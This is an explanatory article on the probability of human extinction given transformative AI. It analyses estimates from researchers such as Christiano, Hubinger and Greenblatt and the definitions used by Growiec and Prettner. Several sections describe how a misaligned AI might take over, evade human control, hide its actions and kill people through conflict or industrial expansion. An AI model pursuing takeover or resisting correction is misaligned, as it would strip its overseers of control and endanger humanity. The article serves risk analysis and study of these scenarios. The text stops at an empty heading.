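# p(doom|TAI): the probability of human extinction given transformative AI

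## What p(doom|TAI) means and where it comes from

p(doom|TAI) is the probability that humanity goes extinct given that transformative AI arrives, where transformative AI means AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. The vertical bar means "given". The better-known term p(doom) is a person's probability that doom happens at all. AI researchers have traded such numbers informally for years, often without saying which of the two they meant, and in September 2026 the numbers reached a very large audience.

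On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting an AI's goals to fit human ones), replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

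Critics suspected marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon answered in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested. That counts against a financial motive in his case, but it has no bearing on whether Hubinger's number is right or what it is a probability of.

Hubinger did not say whether his 10% assumes that superhuman AI arrives, or when he expects it. He evidently had extinction caused by superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work) in mind, because he went on to write that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning it. The 10% might be the overall chance of extinction, allowing for the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence by 2036, or the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if it arrives. The dated wording favours the overall chance,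 and most news outlets took it that way. Even so, converting his figure to p(doom|TAI) requires knowing how likely he thinks arrival is.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, described the risk in two conditional statements without giving a probability. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he wrote that if we build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects humans to lose control of it permanently, and that if this happens, "most people could die".

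### Credence and conditional probability

A figure like Hubinger's is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Nobody arrives at it by counting past extinctions. People usually explain credences in terms of bets. Someone with a credence of 10% considers odds of nine to one against fair, and would be equally willing to take either side of the bet. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the bet is only a way to express how confident someone is. Nick Beckstead, then at the philanthropic Future Fund, explained his own AI estimates this way in 2022. He said they were what he considered fair betting odds, and that they did not rest on detailed published models with strong empirical support.

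A conditional probability is a credence about one thing on the supposition that another is true. For any two claims A and B, provided B has some chance of being true:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose someone imagines 100 futures and thinks they are equally likely. Transformative AI arrives in 50 of them and causes human extinction in 10 of those 50. The probability of extinction if transformative AI arrives, p(doom|TAI), is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The overall probability of extinction from transformative AI is 10 out of 100, or 10%, which equals 50% times 20%.

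The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next century at 10%, and broke the figure down in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He gave about a 50% chance that we create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that we stay in charge of our future if we do. His estimate of the risk is therefore about 10% overall and 20% if we create such an intelligence. Both figures cover any loss of control over our future, which is broader than extinction.

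The table shows the same arithmetic for Hubinger's 10%, treated first as an overall chance and then as a chance that assumes TAI arrives.

| Chance that superhuman AI arrives within the decade | If 10% is the overall chance, extinction given arrival | If 10% assumes arrival, overall chance of extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 8% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

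The distinction between p(doom) and p(doom|TAI) hardly matters to someone who thinks TAI is nearly certain to arrive within ten years, which may be one reason people inside the AI companies so often drop it. It matters much more to someone who puts the chance of arrival at 25%. If that person gives a 10% probability of doom, the chance that TAI kills everyone once it exists is 10% if the estimate already assumes arrival, and 40% if it doesn't.

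Hubinger's ten-year window has to include both the arrival of superintelligence and the extinction. If superintelligence arrives in the ninth year, only one year remains in which extinction would count, so someone could give a modest ten-year figure and still think superintelligence will very probably kill us eventually. Christiano avoided this problem in 2023 by counting from the arrival of the AI. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* records his estimate as a 20% chance that most humans die within 10 years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Someone can hold that view without any opinion about when such AI will arrive.

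### The definition in Growiec and Prettner

The notation p(doom|TAI) comes from economics. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) examine how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much that planner would pay to remove the risk. They note in the first footnote of the April 2026 version that p(doom) typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. The narrower p(doom|TAI) "refers to human extinction following the arrival of superintelligent, transformative AI", which they describe as "broadly agreed to be the prime contributor to p(doom)".

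"Doom" in p(doom|TAI) means human extinction. This is narrower than existential risk, which Growiec and Prettner explain in a footnote, in Ord's words, as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. Existential risk also includes futures where people survive in a permanently and drastically worse state. However, when Growiec and Prettner add up the paths to "AI doom", they count permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

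Taken literally, "following" in the definition requires only that extinction come later than the AI, with no deadline or causal link. On that reading, almost anyone would put the probability close to 100%. Growiec and Prettner explain in another footnote that if there is a small, constant hazard of extinction from any source, extinction is certain eventually, and the expected wait is one divided by the hazard. At a hazard of one in 10,000 a year, humanity would have 10,000 years on average. So the definition needs either "because of" or "within so many years", and preferably both. Growiec and Prettner clearly intend a causal reading, since their model describes AI systems that take over decision-making with goals that conflict with human flourishing, or with goals that later go wrong and resist correction. They also say that putting a number on doom requires a fixed time horizon.

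Growiec and Prettner's model is narrower than the definition in their footnote because it leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people. If a terrorist group used transformative AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, that would fit the definition but would not be included in the calculation. They accept that the total risk from transformative AI is therefore greater than the risk they analyse.

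The condition "superintelligent, transformative" sets two requirements. Growiec and Prettner call AI transformative if it lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, while "superintelligent" describes how far the machines surpass us. Someone who expects AI to automate the economy but remain only modestly more intelligent than humans could give quite different answers depending on which adjective the question stressed. The condition also has no date, although Growiec and Prettner list short timelines among their reasons for thinking alignment is hard. By that argument, transformative AI would be more dangerous in 2030 than in 2070, and news that it is coming sooner should raise p(doom|TAI) as well as the chance of arrival.

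Transformative AI's contribution to p(doom) is the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance of extinction if it does, so whether it is the "prime contributor" depends on both numbers. For someone who thought such AI would certainly cause extinction, but gave it a 1% chance of ever existing, it would add one percentage point to p(doom), and that person might reasonably worry more about engineered pandemics. The claim of broad agreement is therefore partly a claim about timelines. It fits Ord's figures, in which AI accounts for 10 percentage points of a total of about 17. Growiec and Prettner's formula also gives the product, p(doom), so a reader who wants p(doom|TAI) has to divide it by the probability of arrival.

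### Where the conditional form comes from

The term "p(doom)" was in use before the condition "given TAI" was added. It probably first appeared in May 2009, when Tim Tyler, a programmer, used it in a comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning whose members took an early interest in AI risk. Tyler wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that doom sells. He was writing about the end of the world in general.

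Two years later, in *Interview Series On Risks From AI*, a series of email interviews with researchers that began in 2011, Kruel asked how likely it was that AI capable of modifying itself would wipe out humanity within 100 years. He also wrote the question in symbols as a conditional probability, that of "human extinction by AI" given the creation of a self-modifying AI that nobody can prove to be harmless. An earlier version of the questionnaire used "badly done AI" as the condition. In his answer to that version, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguished extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI from extinction within a million years. He gave "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for the one-year case and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

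In 2026, Growiec and Prettner listed Legg at "5-50%" among the p(doom) estimates of industry leaders. They omitted that his tentative 2011 reply was about badly built AI and was limited to one year, so the figure appears to be an estimate for AI in general.

In September 2022, the Future Fund offered prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. The first proposition on its list, "P(misalignment x-risk|AGI)", was that if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its future potential because it loses control of the AGI. The fund tied AGI to an economy in which cheap AI can fully replace human labour. It put the probability at 15% and offered $500,000 for published analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35%, with more for larger shifts. Beckstead explained that the fund rewarded only large changes because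 those would have much clearer consequences for its work.

The 15% was his personal credence, which he thought fairly close to other careful work on the subject. It was well above his p(doom). He put AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100, so his credence for AGI by 2070 must have been between those figures, and his overall probability of this catastrophe from AGI built by 2070 was between 3% and 9%. Quoting the 15% without its condition would overstate his alarm, perhaps severalfold. The fund's team resigned within weeks, its backer, FTX, filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead wrote that a payout of the prizes now looked very unlikely.

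Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, revived the idea on a smaller scale, with $225,000 for six winning essays. The second of its two questions was how likely an existential catastrophe from "loss of control over an AGI system" would be, under the same 2070 condition (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023, *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). The judges' own probabilities ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Because they were all answering the same question, loose phrasing in public debate cannot explain this tenfold spread, though they may well have understood "loss of control" differently. One of the organisers said afterwards that the winners, who were mostly more sceptical than the judges, had not collectively changed the judges' views very much.

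Neither contest used Growiec and Prettner's exact definition of p(doom|TAI). Both included non-fatal catastrophes, which raises the estimate, but counted only catastrophes caused by loss of control, which lowers it. They also specified a date for the arrival of AGI but not for the catastrophe.

### How the shorthand reached the news

Outside these circles, p(doom) remained obscure until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 and two of the most eminent AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn publicly about AI. Reporters started using the term that year, mostly to quote a single percentage from a famous person. In a January 2024 forum essay, *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King listed the different things people meant by the term, including death conditional on AGI and death conditional on superintelligence, and recommended that they instead describe the class of events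 they had in mind.

Replies to *Stop talking about p(doom)* on the Effective Altruism Forum took the complaint further. One proposed splitting the term into "p(doom | agi)" and "p(agi)". Another pointed out that p(doom) also doesn't specify what people do about the danger, which makes it sound like a constant of nature even though effective regulation might lower it a great deal. p(doom|TAI) has the same problem. It assumes that transformative AI arrives, but doesn't specify whether that happens after a decade of well-funded safety work or in the middle of a race. Two people who imagine different preparations will give different answers even if they agree about everything else.

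The number reached the wider public without any of this context. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Axios observed that AI researchers speak a "probabilistic dialect" in which 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas most people hear a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. That is a fair account of how the warning sounded, but nobody doubts that Boeing will build more aircraft, so anyone who hears Hubinger's figure this way is assuming that transformative AI will arrive.

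Later explainers still left out the condition that TAI arrives. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, defined p(doom) as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and mentioned AGI only to say that many researchers think its arrival would make doom more likely. He quoted Hinton, whose own figure is 10% to 20%, as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is going on gut feeling. Scribner also warned that some people who give these numbers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

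## What counts as doom: extinction, takeover and lesser losses

The ambiguity that Scribner warned about can change an estimate severalfold. In 2023 Paul Christiano estimated the probabilities of several bad outcomes from AI. He gave 11% to an AI takeover in which most people die and 46% to any irreversible damage to humanity's future, and a reporter could have called either figure his p(doom).

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

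In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) refines the simplest definition of existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, because the universe will stop supporting life, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe in a sense relevant to decisions. The refined definition is not limited to humans because our species might evolve into another one or be replaced by other intelligent and sentient beings. If these successors lived good lives, the disappearance of our species need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view.

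The "doom" in p(doom|TAI) is cruder than this. If conscious AIs replaced us and flourished for a billion years, intelligent and sentient life from Earth would survive, but Growiec and Prettner would still count it as doom because every human would be dead. Greaves allows that AIs without feelings could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe, provided they then created many other beings with good lives. Most people who ask about extinction presumably want to know whether everyone will die, whatever comes afterwards.

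Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who brought the term "existential risk" into use in 2002, applied it both to the annihilation of intelligent life that originated on Earth and to permanent, drastic damage to its potential. Greaves gives examples of existential catastrophes that people survive. A war or pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation might never return. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently, or extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

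These count as existential because of how much of the future's value they destroy, which philosophers can measure in more than one way. On one definition, an event qualifies if it actually destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves thinks this is reasonable but points out that nobody could be sure at the time whether an event qualified. If a dictator used AI to take over the world, people living under the regime couldn't tell whether it would last ten years or for ever. The alternative is to use expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. A takeover that looks permanent is then an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, even if the regime later collapses. Greaves tentatively suggests that Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, is equivalent to a loss of expected value when properly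 understood.

A commenter on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a forum post that put Christiano's estimates into diagrams, objected to sorting every future into "good" or "irreversibly messed up". The commenter's example was a future in which AI secures all political power for a single immortal human. Things are clearly not going well in that future, but whether they are irreversibly bad depends on one person's psychology, and nobody knows enough about that. Someone who judges by expected value can classify this future immediately, but someone who waits for the actual outcome can't, and could reasonably report a lower probability of existential catastrophe while expecting the same events.

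Which events count as existential catastrophes also depends on ethical views. Greaves notes that it is controversial whether premature extinction would be very bad, or bad at all. Some people give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and others think the harm humans do to animals outweighs the value of human lives. Someone with such views could agree with Ord about everything that will happen in the next thousand years and still disagree about which events were existential catastrophes. Extinction leaves less room for this disagreement because it depends only on whether any humans are left.

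### Takeover, disempowerment and global catastrophe

AI takeover means that AI systems make the most important decisions and humans can no longer reverse them. Many people treat this as a catastrophe by definition. Ord's 20% estimate, for example, was for any failure to stay in charge of our future. But in Growiec and Prettner's best scenario, which they call cornucopia, a benevolent AI has permanently taken over. It runs everything, the economy grows at the pace of computing hardware, and people live well. So the "permanent disempowerment" that Growiec and Prettner count as doom must mean losing control to an AI whose goals conflict with human flourishing, or come to conflict with it later, rather than any irreversible loss of control.

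Forecasting surveys define a global catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within a set period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 tournament in which subject experts and people with good records in short-range forecasting answered separate questions about catastrophe and extinction. Humanity could lose a tenth of its people and recover, so a global catastrophe isn't necessarily existential. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe, but it might come about with too few deaths to meet the surveys' definition of a global one.

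The table sorts six imaginary futures by these definitions.

| Future | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | AI takeover | Global catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI seizes control and kills everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI rules permanently and people live in misery under it | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| A cruel dictator rules the world for ever with the help of obedient AI | No | Yes | No | No |
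| A disease designed with AI kills 15% of people and the rest recover | No | No | No | Yes |
| A benevolent AI rules permanently and people flourish | No | Disputed | Yes | No |
| People under AI rule have fewer and fewer children until nobody is left | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |

Premature extinction is nearly always an existential catastrophe, except in Greaves's case where happy successors replace humanity. It is usually a global catastrophe too, unless it happens slowly. Takeover overlaps with all the others, but each of them can happen without it. For example, people could die out in a war or an epidemic without any AI being in charge.

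### How the meanings slip

Growiec and Prettner define doom as extinction but also count disempowerment. In one sentence just before their formula, they call AI doom "human extinction or permanent disempowerment" and then describe its probability as the sum of "the two paths that lead to extinction". This inconsistency is probably a slip, but it affects their welfare calculation, which assumes that utility drops to zero when people die. People who are alive but powerless would still have some welfare, so a planner should pay less to avoid disempowerment than to avoid extinction, unless life under the AI would be worthless.

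A figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is even less clearly an estimate of extinction. When Jim VandeHei of Axios asked him for his p(doom) at a conference in September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), which reported the exchange, described p(doom) as the probability that AI "destroys humanity".

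Amodei did not mention extinction in that answer. A permanent dictatorship or a terrible war fought with AI weapons would surely count as going really, really badly. His two figures also add up to 100%, which excludes a future that is merely disappointing, so he was evidently speaking loosely. Three months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity and had given Amodei's estimate as 10–25%. Growiec and Prettner list the same range among estimates of p(doom), which they took from the website of PauseAI, a campaign group. Scribner described it in September 2026 as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", which is much closer to what Amodei said on stage.

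Unlike Christiano, he didn't break down his 25% figure, so his probability of extinction might be lower by an unknown amount.

### Christiano's separate estimates

Christiano published his numbers to clear up confusion about what he believed. He warned that they were best guesses that changed from day to day, and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure. The main numbers are below, as *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* presents them.

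| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die for other reasons during or soon after the building of AI, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way during rapid technological change | 15% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within 10 years of building powerful AI | 46% |

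The 46% is the sum of 22%, 9% and 15%. His 20% for the death of most humans within ten years is the sum of 11% and 9%. The remaining 26 percentage points, more than half of the 46%, are for futures that are permanently damaged although most people survive the first decade. In some of these, AI takes over but most people live. In the others, people create a lasting dystopia, make unwise commitments they can't undo, or drive themselves crazy.

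If Amodei's bad futures were divided in the same proportions, his 25% would mean about an 11% chance that most people die, and a lower chance of extinction. There's no particular reason to think he would divide them that way, but the calculation gives an idea of how much a headline can exaggerate the risk of extinction by counting every bad future as extinction.

Christiano confused two of these outcomes in the very post he wrote to separate them, so it is not surprising that journalists confuse them too. He gave 9% as the probability that most humans die for reasons other than takeover, but in the sum he called the same 9% an "additional extinction probability". When a reader asked about this, he said he had been imprecise. By "most humans" he meant more than half, which would leave up to four billion people alive.

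### From takeover to extinction

Much of the work on AI risk concerns loss of control, so a person who has thought about the subject often has a probability of takeover and much vaguer ideas about what comes next. To get from takeover to extinction, they need another conditional probability:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction | takeover) + P(extinction without takeover)

Suppose someone thinks takeover is 40% likely and, for simplicity, that extinction can happen only through takeover. If P(extinction | takeover) is 25%, the probability of extinction is 10%. If it is 90%, the probability of extinction is 36%. Two people can therefore agree on how hard it is to control AI and still give figures for extinction that differ by a factor of more than three.

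Christiano's estimates imply a 50% chance that most humans die given takeover (11% divided by 22%). P(extinction | takeover) must be lower than that over his ten-year period, because killing everyone is harder than killing most people. The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that a ruling AI would have no good reason to leave clever antagonists behind it. One reader replied that the chance of billions of deaths given takeover was closer to 50% than 99%.

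Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if misaligned AIs take over, literal extinction is about 25% likely and the expected death toll is about half of the people alive at the time. He described the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, but few people have shown their working in as much detail.

Greenblatt defines takeover as AIs seizing effectively all power while acting egregiously against their developers' intentions. He defines extinction as the death of every human within 300 years, caused by the takeover. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them beyond recognition without their informed consent, or scans their brains into a computer in a way they would reject on reflection. He does not count it as extinction if humanity makes an informed choice to die out. Growiec and Prettner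 define takeover more broadly, to include cases where AI turns out well and cases where people hand over power voluntarily to save money or keep up with competitors. Multiplying Greenblatt's 25% by a probability of takeover in this broader sense would therefore be a mistake.

P(extinction | takeover) also depends on the period chosen, here 300 years. If humanity faced a steady 0.1% chance of extinction each year after a takeover, the chance of extinction would be about 1% within ten years, 26% within 300 years and 63% within a thousand.

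### Why a ruling AI might kill everyone

Greenblatt gives three ways an AI takeover could kill people. AIs might kill people to win or keep power. They might expand industry so far that the Earth becomes uninhabitable, killing people as a by-product. Or they might actively want to kill people or alter them drastically, perhaps because humans feature so heavily in AI training that an AI ends up with odd preferences about them.

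He considers industrial expansion the most dangerous of these. An AI that wanted as much energy and material as possible and cared nothing for us would have no reason to stop when it began to destroy what we need to live. Growiec and Prettner make the same point with their first failure mode, an AI that doesn't care about humans. In their model, a good AI maximises the utility of human consumption over time. The uncaring AI maximises the utility of some other good, such as the paperclips in Bostrom's cartoon example, and spends nothing on human consumption, so people die at once.

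Their other four failure modes are less familiar, and in most of them the AI is trying to look after people:

| Failure mode | What happens | When people die |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow a proxy | The AI provides some of what people need but omits something essential, such as fresh water or oxygen | When the AI has the technology to provide one without the other |
| Too wide a proxy | The AI counts something lethal as part of human welfare, such as a new addictive drug | At once, or when the lethal thing appears |
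| Mounting side effects of growth | Dangers build up and the AI fails to correct for them | At a random time, but eventually with certainty |
| The AI stops working | People depend on machines they cannot run or repair | Perhaps never, if they manage to rebuild |

For the mounting side effects, Growiec and Prettner use a hazard rate, m(t), which is the risk of extinction at each moment. The probability that humanity is still alive at time t is

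M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

In one version of the model, the hazard rises with a power of consumption, so the faster an AI enriches us, the sooner we are likely to die. A corrigible AI would notice the danger and spend more on safety, unlike an AI that fixed its values before anyone discovered it. These side effects include harm to people's minds as well as their bodies, such as the loss of agency and purpose, so they can also leave people permanently incapacitated without causing extinction.

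The model barely covers misaligned AIs that spare people. Growiec and Prettner treat every takeover by a misaligned or non-corrigible AI as doom. This is defensible if doom includes disempowerment, but if doom means extinction, it in effect sets P(extinction | misaligned takeover) at 100%.

### Why it might spare some

Greenblatt is optimistic mainly because he thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. An AI that cared about us only slightly might therefore keep us alive. It might not save the Earth, since he imagines people surviving in a shelter while the oceans boil.

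The AI might also spare us because other beings want us alive. It might meet aliens who would offer it something in return for keeping humans alive. Greenblatt takes seriously the stranger possibility of acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can never communicate, in which each does its part because it predicts that the other will. If beings somewhere care about species like ours, an AI that accepted this reasoning might keep us alive as its part of such a bargain.

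He gives roughly an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, from its own preferences or from trade. A small motive might still not save us, because the AI could be impatient, be racing against other AIs, or never act on such a minor priority. He puts the chance of this failure at 20%, then lowers it to 15% because the AI might have a much stronger motive. Multiplying 85% by the remaining 85% gives about a 72% chance that the AI has enough motive to keep humans alive. He adds a little for AIs that don't want to expand fast, which leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

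An active wish to kill or alter people adds about 4 percentage points to the probability of extinction, and killing during the takeover adds another 5. The total is 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds about 26 percentage points to the 25 from extinction, so he estimates that half of all people die in expectation.

### Where the estimate is most fragile

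Greenblatt's estimate depends almost entirely on the 85% chance that an AI would care even a little. A reader of the Redwood post who accepted the structure of the argument put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Replacing 85% with 12% in Greenblatt's calculation raises the chance of mass death from industrial expansion from about 25% to about 90%.

The reader argued that an AI's concern for humans would survive in a recognisable form only if alignment had mostly succeeded, in which case there would probably have been no takeover. This is a good point, because conditioning on takeover removes many of the futures in which AIs are kind. We therefore have to ask how much the AIs that took over would care about us, rather than the average AI we might build. How far this lowers the chance that they would care depends on whether alignment tends to fail completely or partially. If it fails partially,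 an AI might want power badly enough to take it and still have some liking for people, which would fit Greenblatt's optimism.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, another commenter disputed the inference that an AI that cares slightly about humans would devote a small share of its resources to them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy, and an AI that preferred almost any use of a galaxy to a living Earth would put the galaxy to one of those uses instead of preserving Earth.

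A little mathematics makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose an AI divides its resources, R, between its own projects, x, and human survival, y, and puts a weight w of one billionth on us. If it has diminishing returns, it might maximise

(1 − w) log x + w log y

The best choice is then y = wR, so humans get a billionth of everything, which Greenblatt estimates is enough for them to survive. If the AI instead has constant returns, it maximises (1 − w)x + wy, and the best choice is y = 0. Humans therefore survive only in the first case, even though the AI puts the same weight on their survival in both.

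Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to spend that small share, however large it was in absolute terms. He thinks such preferences are fairly natural, since even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His critics answered that this generalises from a single example. Humans evolved in groups whose members benefited from considering one another, and AIs come about differently. This seems right, but AIs do learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which makes humans a less arbitrary example than octopuses. No experiment on present systems settles whether a much more capable AI would have such preferences.

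The idea that trade would protect humanity also drew doubts. If several beings were willing to pay for humanity, some might want to keep us in storage, or in a zoo designed to their own taste. One commenter thought the chance that trade saves people from something like death was at most 50%.

Greenblatt and several commenters also disagreed about whether an AI would kill people during the takeover itself. Greenblatt observed that human coups are surprisingly bloodless and thought this would carry over to AI, at least in part. The commenters objected that people who lead coups want a population to rule, while an AI might have no use for one and strong reason to remove an intelligent adversary. Greenblatt answered that rulers of mineral-rich countries need very few citizens and still seldom gain from mass killing. He also argued that an AI able to build up power gradually would only provoke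 a stronger response by killing people early. Both sides may be right about different AIs. Greenblatt himself thinks weaker AIs would have more reason to kill, because humans could still threaten them.

He became somewhat less optimistic after the discussion, raising his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25% to about 35%. He put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. He had previously put the chance of extinction from expansion alone at 15%, so if the 25% for extinction also covers only expansion, his total for extinction given takeover would now be about a third. Another reader worked through the same questions and expected about 89% of people to die given takeover, partly because a misaligned AI might not calmly weigh the downsides of its options. People seriously use estimates from a quarter to nine tenths,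 and the arguments so far give no strong reason to rule out either end.

### Whether it could kill everyone

All of this assumes that an AI in charge of the world could kill everyone if it chose to. That assumption was examined by a team at RAND, an American research organisation that spent much of the cold war studying nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove this by looking at nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate.

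Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but that they couldn't rule it out. A nuclear war would most likely leave survivors, even if it used every existing warhead. They found engineered disease and deliberate, extreme alteration of the atmosphere harder to dismiss. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and he thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.

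According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and could keep operating without human support. The team examined whether an AI could cause extinction, but not whether it would try.

These requirements make extinction look unlikely today, but they are much weaker grounds for a low P(extinction | takeover). An AI that had already taken over would control the key physical systems, would have little need to hide and could probably maintain itself. Of the four requirements, only the objective would remain in doubt. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* criticised the study on similar grounds. It argues that humans will probably never regain control once they have lost it, so an AI that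 failed at first, or was in no hurry, could have billions of years to finish. Isolated groups of people could well survive a single disaster, but they would be much less likely to survive an opponent that can keep looking for them.

The requirement for an objective is also open to question. Vermeer writes that none of the RAND team's scenarios could happen by accident. That may be true of the three threats they examined, but it doesn't extend to Greenblatt's main scenario, in which people die as a by-product of industry, or to Growiec and Prettner's failure modes, in which they die because an AI gets human welfare wrong or fails to correct a danger in time.

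### Extinction without a takeover

A takeover by hostile machines is only one of the ways AI might lead to extinction. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the possibilities by who, if anyone, intends to kill. An event is unintentional if no one does. Otherwise, the intent belongs to a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. Any event that kills all or almost all humans must fit at least one of these five categories, and an event that fits several is placed in the first. If the intent is to kill only some people but nearly everyone dies as a result, the event still counts as intentional.

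In three of the five categories, humans are the ones who intend to kill. A war between states that had handed their weapons to automated systems could end in extinction without any AI seeking power. Cases like this belong to the last term of the formula, P(extinction without takeover), and Greenblatt's 25% does not apply to them. Growiec and Prettner's model also leaves most of them out.

The unintentional case is harder to classify. In Critch and Tsimerman's illustration, AI systems gradually come to do most of the work and hold most political offices, often with public approval. Humans lose their economic and political influence, and eventually the machine economy no longer leaves them enough to live on. This is a takeover by Growiec and Prettner's definition, but probably not by Greenblatt's, because he excludes power that AIs acquire through trade with humans if they largely keep their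 side of the bargain. A forecaster who added up Greenblatt's takeovers and the deliberate human killings could miss this case.

Critch and Tsimerman also count the killing of "almost all" humans, so their category is wider than extinction, but it excludes extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. They focus on killing because it is more abrupt and arguably more urgent, and they apologise in case the omission is a mistake. The omission could be large, since a comfortable population that slowly stopped having children under AI rule would also go extinct. For Greenblatt, it would matter whether those people had made an informed choice.

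### Whether to drop the word

Adding the missing condition to p(doom), as one reply to Isaac King's essay proposed, solves only part of the problem. Someone who says "given TAI" can still leave listeners guessing whether doom means that everyone is dead. King's own proposal, to drop the term and name the outcome, removes that ambiguity.

There is a case for using "doom" to cover both extinction and takeover. Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same whether extinction is 10% or 90% likely given takeover, because a takeover that left people alive would still disempower them and probably ruin most of the future. Christiano has said much the same about his own priorities. For people who mainly want to prevent takeover, the probability of takeover is the useful figure, and arguing about how many people would survive it can seem like a distraction.

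Most people who hear these numbers want to know whether they and their children will survive. The answer might also affect what governments do. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts without preventing a takeover in the long run. Such measures matter more to someone who cares mainly about people alive today than to someone who cares mainly about the next million years.

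Naming the outcomes also lets other people check the numbers. On the podcast *Doom Debates*, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put his p(doom) at about 12% and his probability of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A listener calculated that this implied at least a 75% chance that doom, if it comes, means extinction by 2050, which he thought much too high. His own p(doom) was 60% and his probability of extinction by 2050 was 10%, so he put that chance at 17%. The two men seem to disagree widely if only their p(doom) figures are compared, but they give nearly the same probability of extinction by 2050.

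## What counts as the arrival of transformative AI, and over what period

Two people who both use "doom" to mean extinction can still give very different values for p(doom|TAI) because they mean different things by "transformative AI". One may be picturing software that does most office work, and the other a system that outthinks all of humanity. They may also allow different lengths of time for the extinction to happen.

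### The definitions in use

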